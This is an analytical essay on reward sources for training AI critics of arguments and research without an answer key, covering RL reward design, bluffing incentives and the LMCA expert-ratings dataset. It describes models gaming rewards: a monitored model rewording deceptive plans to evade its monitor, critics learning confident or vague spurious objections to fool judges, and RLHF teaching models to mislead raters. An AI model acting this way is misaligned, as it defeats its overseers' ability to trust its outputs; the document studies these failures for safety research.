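# Reward sources for training AI critics of arguments and research when no answer key exists

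## What a critic is rewarded for, and what is missing without an answer key

An AI critic is a language model that reads a text and writes objections to it. The text may be a program, proof, philosophical argument or research plan, written by a person or another model. Developers build critics mainly because people who check the work of AI systems miss errors, and will probably miss more as the work gets harder. Researchers call efforts to help these people scalable oversight. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic at OpenAI to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases.

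Code and mathematics suit the training of critics because somebody can check the result. An objection to a program amounts to a claim that the program misbehaves, which a reviewer can test by running it. For an argument about free will, or a plan for keeping AI systems safe, there is usually nothing to run, but the trainer still has to score every objection. As substitutes for an answer key, researchers have tried or proposed ratings by experts, judge models fitted to those ratings, rubrics taken from published papers, peer reviews, the results of experiments, the revisions that objections lead to, skill carried over from maths and code, and debates that reward a critic for convincing a judge.

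### From objection to weight update

Developers train critics by reinforcement learning (RL). In each round, the trainer gives the critic a position, meaning the argument, proposal or paper under criticism, and the critic writes an objection. A judge, which can be a program, a person or another model, gives the objection a numerical reward. An update rule then changes the critic's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make objections with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. A training run repeats this over a large set of texts.

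Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, write the loop down formally. A model called the actor receives a question x and gives an answer y. The critic reads both and writes a critique c. The actor reads the critique and writes a second answer, y'. Training then looks for the critic's weights that make the average value of

r_c(x, y, c, y')

as large as possible, minus a penalty that grows as the critic drifts away from the model it started as. The trainer chooses the reward function r_c. Nothing else in the expression concerns whether the critique is true, so if truth is to matter at all it has to get in through r_c.

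The trainer often samples several critiques of the same text and compares them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a method like this and normalises the rewards within each group. A critique then benefits from scoring higher than the others in its group, so a small but steady preference in the judge's scoring can be enough to determine which critiques the training reinforces.

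### The checks that code and mathematics allow

The simplest check compares the critic's verdict on a text with a known one. If an answer key marks the actor's answer as wrong, a critic that calls it wrong gets a reward of 1 and a critic that calls it right gets 0. Xi and colleagues use this reward in the first stage of their training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version for proofs. Mathematicians score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic predicts the score. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the two numbers, so a critic that predicts 0.5 for a proof scored 0 still gets 0.5.

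Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a critic given a flawed proof can earn the full reward by predicting the right score, even if the errors it cites are not in the proof. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the critic's objections are correct.

A second check comes closer to testing the objection itself, because the trainer knows of a particular flaw in the text. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working code and describe each bug as though they had caught it in review. Raters who saw these descriptions when comparing critiques agreed with each other more than raters who had no reference bug. For proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a model compare the errors the critic reports with those that experts marked. It also counts the critic as successful when both the critic and the experts treat the proof as correct.

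Finally, the trainer can reward a critique for improving the work. The actor answers again after reading the critique, and the trainer checks the new answer against the answer key. Xi and colleagues found that this reward trained poor critics when they used it alone. Rewarding a correct second answer produced a cautious critic that left wrong answers uncorrected. Rewarding mostly the change from a wrong answer to a right one produced an aggressive critic that also led the actor to abandon right answers. Their remedy was to train on the known verdict first and keep that reward in place afterwards. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same problem by sorting each exchange according to whether the answer was right before and after the critique, with a penalty for spoiling a correct answer and a modest reward for leaving one alone. Both methods require knowing whether the first answer was correct, so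 the revision test also depends on the verdict.

### The same checks on a safety proposal

Here is an invented example of a proposal that researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) might post for comment.

> We should train the next model under a monitor, a smaller model that reads the first model's written reasoning and flags any passage in which it plans to mislead someone. Each flag lowers the first model's reward. When fewer than one transcript in 100,000 draws a flag, we should give the model unsupervised work, because a model that has stopped planning deception is honest.

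Objection A is that the penalty falls only on plans the monitor catches, so training can lower the flag rate either by removing the plans or by rewording them until the monitor misses them, and the developer sees the same low rate either way. Objection B is that a smaller model cannot understand a larger one, so the flags carry no information.

Objection A targets the step the whole proposal depends on. Objection B sounds at least as confident but is much worse, because recognising a plan written out in plain words is often easier than devising it, and a monitor that misses half the plans still provides some information. Objection B is spurious, meaning that it sounds plausible but is false, irrelevant or too weak to matter. A good training signal would reward the critic for A and not for B.

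The trainer can't reward critics for matching a known verdict on the proposal, because none exists. A defender of the proposal could accept Objection A in full and still think the scheme is better than no monitor, while another researcher could call it dangerous because it creates false confidence. Even if the trainer decreed that the proposal is unsound, Objections A and B would earn the same reward, since both lead to that verdict. Shao and colleagues found the same problem in proof grading, but it is harder to fix here, because a mathematician can check whether a disputed step in a proof follows, whereas two capable readers may disagree about how much of Objection B holds up.

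The trainer could plant a flaw by changing "fewer than" to "more than" in the last sentence, but a critic would mostly learn proofreading from that. To plant a flaw in the reasoning, the editor has to be sure that the passage was sound before the edit and is worse after it. A programmer can check both by running the code. The proposal above was already open to Objection A before any edit, and a critic that reported that flaw instead of the planted one would earn nothing.

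In reply to Objection A, the author revises the proposal by adding a second monitor whose flags never affect the reward. The revision is probably better, though the second monitor might have the same blind spots as the first. There is no test suite to run, so someone has to read both versions and form an opinion. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* includes a reward of this kind for writing tasks. A judge model is given the original and the revision without the critique, and returns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. This reward reflects the judge's preference between two texts, so Objection B could also earn a high reward if the author answers it with a fluent new paragraph on how large a monitor ought to be.

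### Conceptual questions

This proposal raises questions of the kind that *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls conceptual. Roughly, a conceptual question has no realistically accessible ground truth (an accepted correct answer against which to check a judgement) and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. The paper's standard examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, does not qualify, because mathematicians agree on what would count as an answer even though nobody has one. Whether a certain chemical can cause cancer is not a conceptual question either. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In the theory of voting, for example, whether a set of axioms is consistent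 is a mathematical question, while whether the axioms capture what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual one.

Having no ground truth is different from having ground truth that is expensive or late, and the monitoring proposal raises questions of all three kinds. A laboratory could test whether the penalty leads present-day models to hide their plans by building models with known deceptive aims, but this would be too expensive to do for every objection in a training run. Whether a particular model will misbehave over three years of unsupervised work also has an answer, but it arrives too late to serve as a reward. More money or time would not settle whether "has stopped planning deception" is an adequate account of honesty.

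Existing definitions classify questions as conceptual by whether their answers can be obtained in practice. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, an early notice about the same dataset, counts forecasts of far-future events as conceptual. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with limited empirical evidence and no practically verifiable answer, where one has to rely heavily on argument. This is sensible if the aim is to describe what a model has to be good at, but someone designing a reward also needs to separate questions whose answers are expensive or delayed from questions that have no answer. A trainer can audit a judge by paying for a few dozen expensive answers, or by scoring old forecasts once their dates have passed, but can't do either when no answer exists.

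How much of safety research is conceptual matters because developers hope to hand much of this research to AI systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly hopeful about the part that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and wants to use it to help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried. They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random mistakes by raters would average out over a long training run, but a model can learn to exploit mistakes that raters make repeatedly. They therefore claim that direct training on human feedback is not enough for such tasks, because human approval does not indicate correctness.

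### When bluffing pays

A judge can see that Objection A is better than Objection B without settling whether the monitoring proposal is sound. The obvious approach is therefore to reward the critic whenever a judge accepts its objection. The following model illustrates what this reward encourages, using made-up numbers and no experimental data.

An accepted objection earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The judge accepts sound objections with probability p and spurious ones with probability q. The critic may also report "no serious flaw", which earns a fixed amount r0. To bluff is to submit a spurious objection after finding nothing. The expected rewards are then:

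| What the critic has found | Submit an objection | Report "no serious flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| A real flaw | p | r0 |
| Nothing | q | r0 |

In the bottom row, a critic that has found nothing gains by bluffing whenever q exceeds r0. This is true whatever the value of p, so a judge that recognises every good objection still doesn't prevent bluffing if it also accepts bad ones. In the top row, a critic that has found a real flaw does better to keep quiet whenever r0 exceeds p. To get honest reports in both cases, the trainer needs to set r0 above q and below p.

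With p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and r0 = 0.5, the critic does best by raising real objections and staying silent when it has none. A real objection earns 0.8 on average and a bluff earns 0.3, compared with 0.5 for silence. If r0 is zero, so that only objections are rewarded, bluffing earns more on average than silence with any judge that sometimes accepts spurious objections.

Real critics will often be unsure whether an objection is sound. Let b be the probability that it is. The objection's chance of acceptance is then bp + (1 − b)q, and submitting it has a higher expected reward than staying silent if b is greater than (r0 − q)/(p − q). With the numbers above, the critic should submit the objection when it is more than 40% confident.

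The nearest published argument, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), concerns exam-style grading. The paper shows that if a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveyed give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than t confident. Giving a critic a reward of r0 for silence has the same effect, and r0 = 0.5 sets up the same choice as giving nothing for silence and deducting one point for each rejected objection. The important difference is that the exam-taker must be confident that its answer is correct, while the critic must be confident that its objection will be accepted.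 In the basic exam model the grader has the answer key, so a guess is rewarded only if it is right, though Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong bluff may occasionally pass when language models do the grading. For a critic of arguments, bluffing is rewarded mainly when a wrong objection passes.

Judges sometimes accept spurious objections. One argument in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. An objection to it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports a belief, and the moral content comes in with the second premise. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and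 called it an excellent critique.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) comes closer to measuring q. It tested an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, as a judge before and after fitting it to expert ratings. Before the fitting, the model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written objections that experts had rated as junk, and to 10% of the human-written junk. If the trainer counts 0.9 as acceptance, q for model-written objections is close to the 0.3 in the illustration. The sample was small (58 objections) and partly selected for being hard for judge models, so the figure may well be too high for ordinary objections.

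### Reward hacking, or how q rises

So far we have treated q as a fixed property of the judge, but training the critic can change q even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the critic's spurious objections come in two styles. The judge accepts 10% of the plainly worded ones and 60% of the ones that quote a line of the text and sound confident. If 60% of the critic's bluffs are plain and 40% are confident, q is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. RL reinforces the confident bluffs because they earn more than the alternatives. Once the critic's bluffs are all confident, q is 0.6. A bluff then earns 0.6 on average, while silence earns 0.5, so r0 = 0.5 no longer deters bluffing. It was always too low to deter the confident bluffs, but this was hard to see from the average of 0.3.

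AI researchers call this reward hacking, where the model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, including flawed objections that the judge fails to catch.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence of the same effect with human judges. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper compares training on an imperfect reward with training on a perfect one, in question answering and programming. Under the perfect reward, the models' answers became more correct, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and so did the false positive rate, which is the rate at which evaluators accept wrong answers and the counterpart of q. The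 experiment does not involve critics or philosophical arguments, and it could detect the problem only because its tasks had known answers. I expect the effect to be at least as large on conceptual questions, but harder to detect.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in domains where labels exist, rewards from a model's judgements trained about as well as true labels until prolonged training taught the generator to fool the evaluator. Stopping early helped, as did mixing in a small amount of ground truth. For a conceptual question, only early stopping is readily available, and it limits how much the critic can learn. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes optimising models against its judge as a next step and expects reward hacking to be a major challenge.

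### Why the trainer cannot pay for correct silence

The trainer could respond by raising r0. With p still at 0.8 and q now at 0.6, setting r0 to 0.7 restores the right incentives in theory. But to notice that q has risen, experts would have to check which accepted objections were spurious, and the judge was supposed to save them that work.

A higher r0 also weakens the incentive to look for flaws. The trainer gives r0 for every report of "no serious flaw", even when the text is badly flawed, so a critic that reads nothing and always reports no flaw gets r0 each time. Suppose a diligent critic finds a real flaw in one text out of ten and honestly reports none in the other nine. At r0 = 0.5 it averages 0.53 against the lazy critic's 0.50, and at r0 = 0.7 it averages 0.71 against 0.70, so its advantage for much more work falls from 0.03 to 0.01.

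The trainer wants to reward silence only when silence is correct. The maths systems can do this. *AdvancedMathBench* gives credit for agreeing that a correct proof is correct, and *ReCrit* rewards leaving a correct answer alone. To do the same for the monitoring proposal, the trainer would have to know that it has no serious flaw, and there is no answer key to supply that verdict. Getting the verdict from the judge is harder than having it assess Objection A, because the judge would have to rule out every good objection that anyone might raise instead of following one line of reasoning.

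Shao and colleagues have an approximation that works for proofs. They sample many independent critiques and label a proof correct if none of them reports an issue that survives a second check. But if ten critics each submit a spurious objection to a sound argument, and the judge accepts each objection independently with probability q = 0.3, the chance that it rejects all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3%. Nearly every sound argument would then go into the training data as flawed, and a critic that correctly reported no flaw would lose its reward. Taking a majority vote over several judgements of each objection would lower q if the errors were random, but it does little if the judge always wrongly accepts the same kind of objection.

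## Expert ratings of objections: the LMCA dataset

The most direct substitute for an answer key is an expert who grades each objection. Cooper and colleagues built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset this way. Each entry contains a position, an objection to it, and one or more experts' ratings of the objection. A trainer could use ratings like these to reward a critic or to check a cheaper judge. Both uses assume that experts who can't settle a question can still grade an objection to someone's answer.

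The dataset has two versions. The paper dated September 2025 describes 951 objections and 1,458 ratings. Cooper and colleagues announced a larger version in August 2026, with 1,461 objections to 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Most of the published detail on how the raters worked and how much they agreed is about the 2025 version.

### Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues start from the claim that, on philosophical issues, people can evaluate an argument more easily than a conclusion. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks actions by the total good they produce. Bob could object that in cases like the trolley problem, people's sense of right and wrong seems to depend on more than consequences. Or he could argue that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice hasn't addressed these objections,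 people can see that both are sensible without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. If she has limited her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. The trolley objection is more central, but it will always depend on intuition, whereas Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute.

All of these judgements depend on what Alice has already said, so the paper emphasizes context. The same sentence about infinite amounts of good can be a serious objection to one text and a pointless one to another. Cooper and colleagues also think raters sometimes do better with a narrow question, such as how central an objection is, than with a general question about its quality.

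Their evidence for the claim is that few big debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports only a modest version of the claim, because two philosophers can agree that the trolley problem matters and still disagree about whether it removes a tenth or nine tenths of the case for utilitarianism. A reward has to be a number, so the trainer needs them to agree roughly on how much it removes.

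### Where the positions and objections came from

Books are the largest source of positions in the 2025 version, with 168. Another 108 come from magazines, blogs and online forums, 68 mainly from language models and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. The team wrote 27 by hand and adapted 28 from other datasets, most of them transcripts of competitive debates. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. When *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* came out, only a small minority of entries concerned AI safety or decision theory, the areas the team cares about most, but the team planned to raise their share.

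Language models wrote 478 of the 951 objections. The team generated a large number, had its best judge models rate them, and picked out objections on which those judges disagreed. It added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. Because of this selection, LMCA is a hard test for a judge, and a judge's error rate on LMCA is a poor estimate of its error rate on the objections a critic writes during training.

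Raters do not see who or what wrote an objection, though some early ratings predate this rule. Rating a short position and objection takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, and some ratings take more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, scoring 100,000 objections in a training run would take about 16,700 hours of expert time, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Experts can therefore grade a sample, but they can't score every objection during training.

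### Seven ratings for each objection

Raters score every objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Higher scores are better on five of them. A higher dead weight score is worse, and Cooper and colleagues treat single issue as a description of the objection, not a measure of its quality.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | The position would collapse |
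| Strength | How far the objection refutes the claims it attacks | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection states is true | It makes no false claim |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort | The meaning is reasonably precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | The text is all padding |
| Single issue | Whether the objection keeps to one point | It makes one point only |
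| Overall | How good the objection is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

Centrality and strength work like changes in probability. A centrality of p means that if the attacked claims were false, a reader who had accepted the position should reduce their confidence in it by a proportion p. Suppose a position holds that Z is 75% likely because X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would establish Z. An objection that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because the probability of Z falls from 75% to 50% if X is false. If the objection halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives one sixth, the share of the position that the objection refutes.

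The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either score alone, because raters often reach similar products with different scores. For example, one objection in the dataset argues that approval voting, in which voters can back as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically. Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The objection can be read as a fairly successful attack on a large claim or a very successful attack on a smaller one. The products are 0.335 and 0.320, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

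The overall score starts from this product. The rater then raises it for insight and good writing, or lowers it for errors, vagueness and padding.

Several rules in the rubric deal with objections that merely sound good. Confident wording does not make an objection stronger. Merely complaining that a position fails to justify its claims generally scores zero, and an appeal to what most philosophers believe adds nothing. Raters also give no credit for a remark that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know it and hold the position anyway. One example is replying that a policy could have other downsides without naming any. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly judge the objection against the plausible reading on which it does worst.

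Under one rule, an objection that points out an obvious loophole in a proposed method for aligning AI should still score high, even if the author could patch the loophole. Objection A to the monitoring proposal fits this rule almost exactly. Objection B would probably get a high centrality rating, because the scheme is pointless if the flags carry no information, but a low strength rating, because the objection gives almost no reason to think that they carry none.

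The rubric is less effective at discouraging critics from listing many arguments in the hope that one is right. Adding failed arguments to an objection usually leaves the product of strength and centrality unchanged, so nine wrong points and one right one usually earn the same product as the right point alone. A critic rewarded on the product would learn to list everything it could think of. The overall score only partly discourages this. The rubric suggests that a perfect refutation buried in a vague and error-filled text might get 0.5 instead of 1, which still rewards a critic for listing ten points when it can't tell which one is right.

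### The Aunt Dahlia argument

The dataset also contains a good objection to the argument about Aunt Dahlia, which begins in almost the same words as the bad one. According to both, the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought", because one of its premises contains a hidden "ought". The good objection places it in the second premise instead of the first. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has to include the moral claim that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The three experts who scored the bad objection near zero gave this one overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

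All three experts gave the bad objection full marks for centrality and clarity, found no dead weight in it, and agreed that it keeps to a single issue. It scored poorly only on strength (0, 0 and 0.10) and correctness (0.20, 0 and 0). Spurious objections from a well-trained critic will probably score similarly, because relevance, clarity and focus are easier to learn than correctness.

Claude Opus 4, which called the bad objection excellent, gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. In its reasoning, it wrote that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", which should have settled the matter. It then claimed that the premise covertly introduces moral content through the content of the belief, and treated this as a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Techniques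 such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt got models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all of these failures.

### Measuring a judge against the experts

To compare a model's ratings with an expert's, the 2025 paper uses a custom weighted loss. Writing Δ for the difference between the two ratings, the loss for one objection is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|.

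Zero means perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible result. If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the formula shrinks to half the difference in overall scores plus half the difference in clarity, because an expert who can't work out what an objection means can't reliably rate the rest. For Opus 4 and Cooper on the bad Aunt Dahlia objection, the calculation is:

| Item | Cooper | Opus 4 | Contribution to the loss |
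|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.73 |

Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of this objection give a loss of only 0.02 against Cooper's. All of it comes from his correctness score of 0.20, which arguably fits the rubric better than Cooper's, since the objection makes one true claim, that the argument is valid.

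The paper's other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, looks only at the order in which a judge puts objections to the same position. Take two objections that the expert gave overall scores of r1 and r2, with r1 the higher. The judge's loss on the pair is

- 0 if it also scores the first objection higher,
- r1 − r2 if it scores the second one higher,
- (r1 − r2)/2 if it scores them equally.

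The average error is the mean loss over the pairs for each position, averaged over all positions. Swapping two objections that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02, which is reasonable because a gap that small may be noise. Swapping the two Aunt Dahlia objections, which Cooper scored 1 and 0, gives a loss of 1. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

Mean squared error, the usual choice for numerical predictions, would mislead here because it rewards caution. Suppose experts gave only zeros and ones, and a judge picked the right one 80% of the time. Its mean squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it stated the same opinions as 0.17 and 0.83, although it would understand the arguments no better. Squared error also rewards a judge for knowing the average. In 2025 only a few of the most capable models beat the trivial strategy of giving every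 objection the dataset's mean score of a little over 0.3. That strategy would be useless as a reward, because every objection would earn the same amount and training would have nothing to reinforce.

Ranking avoids both problems, but it needs at least two rated objections to the same position, and only 279 of the 442 positions in the 2025 version had them. It also discards the absolute scores, which a trainer needs in order to reward a critic for reporting "no serious flaw" when it has no worthwhile objection. A judge could rank ten objections perfectly without showing whether the best one deserves a higher reward than that report. The custom loss takes absolute scores into account, but a judge whose only fault is scoring every objection too high does badly on it until someone recalibrates its scores.

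According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the headline score for the 2026 version is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A judge loses no points for rating everything 0.2 too high or for using only half the scale.

### How far the experts agreed

Three people each rated more than a hundred of the objections that Cooper had also rated. The table compares their custom weighted loss with GPT-5's, both measured against Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5 was the best judge model in the 2025 paper.

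| Second rater | Objections in common with Cooper | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The experts agreed with Cooper somewhat more closely than GPT-5 did, though Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. Oesterheld's average disagreement with Cooper was two thirds the size of GPT-5's. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance, and newer models have since come closer.

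A more intensive test used 52 objections to 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them and two others rated some, at first without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed. Each rater's average loss against the group's final average rating was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

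Much of the early disagreement seems to have come from oversights. Cooper's first ratings had a loss of 0.123 against the final average. She then went over nearly all of them again, before the discussion and without seeing the other raters' scores, and her loss fell to 0.077. She could consult the best judge models' ratings during this second pass, but thought they added little beyond the benefit of a second look. Having the same expert review their ratings may therefore be an easy way to remove errors from ratings collected for training.

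The comparison with GPT-5 somewhat favors the experts, because the final average includes their own ratings but not GPT-5's. With four raters, a person's distance from the group average is only three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Discussion can also lead raters to agree for reasons other than the merits, whatever their instructions.

Even so, the test produced the best evidence for the thesis behind LMCA. Raters agreed closely on the strength of one objection while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The thesis predicts such results, though one example is weak evidence. The discussions reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters.

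Three disagreements stayed large. In one of them, raters understood the text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another objection uses an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to draw out an intuition. It responds to the position that lack of money makes people less able to use their freedom but not less free, because people are unfree only when others actively interfere. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated this objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

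The last disagreement was about what someone holding the position would already have considered. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A rater who thinks anyone proposing forced relocation must already have weighed that right will give the objection little credit for mentioning it.

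Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a model giving the best possible ratings would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' scores, because those scores are noisy. If each score is the objection's true quality plus independent random error, a correlation of 0.85 means that quality accounts for about 72% of the variation in scores (0.85 squared) and error for the remaining 28%. The estimate doesn't account for mistakes that the raters share. If they all overrate the same kind of objection, their agreement goes up, and so does the estimated ceiling. A model with a correlation well above 0.85 would therefore probably have learned the raters' habits as well as the quality of objections.

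### One rater, one panel

A model trained on this dataset would mostly learn Cooper's rating habits. She rated 946 of the 951 objections in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version, while the next most active rater in 2025 covered 211. The team said in 2025 that it would probably have more objections rated or checked twice, but the average number of ratings per objection fell from 1.53 in the 2025 version to 1.46 in the 2026 version. Many objections have only one score, so averaging the experts' scores changes little for most of the dataset.

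Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest judge models. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses cases where she and the models are wrong in the same direction, because there is no large disagreement to prompt a recheck.

Adding raters would help less if they came from the same circle. Six people contributed ratings to the 2025 version, and four of them wrote the paper. They worked out the rubric and its difficult cases together, so part of their agreement reflects a shared understanding of the scale that another group of philosophers might not have. Cooper and colleagues concede that different raters might have produced different results. They found that differences of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but like-minded raters would produce that pattern too. In a better test, committed opponents, such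 as utilitarians and their critics, would rate the same objections to utilitarianism. They would also rate the conclusions on the same scale, because the thesis is that arguments are *easier* to evaluate than conclusions, and the paper reports no matching ratings for conclusions.

Sometimes a rater can't rate the argument without taking a view on the conclusion. If a position rests openly on the existence of God and the objection simply denies it, the rater has to decide how strong the denial is. In a subtler case from the dataset, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view attractive at first, so the objection looks fairly strong, but philosophers have raised serious problems for the view,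 and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score. The raters tried to strike a balance, but did not always do so consistently.

Style is another weak point, because raters can often tell that a language model wrote an objection even though they do not see its source. Model-written objections in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the team are almost always strong. A rater could mark down an objection because it reads like a model's work, and a judge could do well on the dataset by learning to recognise who wrote each objection. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* partly addresses the second problem. Its judge, fitted to the ratings, kept most of its improvement on reworded objections, though some superficial cues could survive rewording.

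A critic in training may gain more reward from being vague than from being fluent. Cooper and colleagues describe objections that hint at a good point without quite making it, and models that seem to make a correct point by accident, then show in the next sentence that they have not understood it. An expert who knows the good version of the objection can easily read it into the text. A critic trained with RL would quickly learn to exploit this, because a vague hint at a familiar objection is much easier to produce than the objection itself. The clarity rating discourages vagueness, and so would choosing positions that can be refuted only by a long and specific argument, as the paper suggests.

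The ratings are most trustworthy at the ends of the scale. When raters disagreed over whether an objection deserved 0.01 or 0.1, they usually found a concrete reason for the difference through discussion. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no such reason for differences of up to 0.3. LMCA is therefore better suited to training a judge to reject very weak objections than to training it to choose between two decent ones.

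### Keeping the disagreements

Some researchers on argument quality object to treating disagreement between raters as noise. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue that several assessments of the same argument can be valid and that no single correct one exists. On this view, called perspectivism, datasets should keep each rater's scores, and models should learn how assessments vary between people. Only 24 of the 103 argument quality datasets they reviewed had kept the individual ratings. They also criticise excluding raters who disagree with their peers, because it assumes that the dissenters are wrong and leaves a panel more uniform than the public.

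The researchers' own analysis shows how much agreement can depend on the choice of panel. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On 304 arguments from online debates, three experts reached 0.443 for overall quality, even though they had devised the rating scheme. Students without experience in the field reached 0.233, and paid online workers reached 0.140. When the researchers pooled the experts with the students, alpha fell to 0.126.

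Romberg and colleagues then imagined a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average ratings, and compared its predictions with the students' averages. On a scale from 1 to 3, the predictions would be off by 0.686 on average, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. A judge that reproduced LMCA's ratings perfectly might likewise poorly predict other careful readers' judgments. LMCA can't be used to test this because it has no second group of raters with a different makeup.

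These agreement figures are not directly comparable with LMCA's, because they use a different statistic and the rating scheme covers rhetoric as well as logic, including whether an argument would persuade its audience. LMCA's raters mostly judge whether an objection refutes a position, which depends less on taste. But rhetoric can't explain all of the disagreement, because the experts' alpha for cogency, the most purely logical quality tested, was only 0.372.

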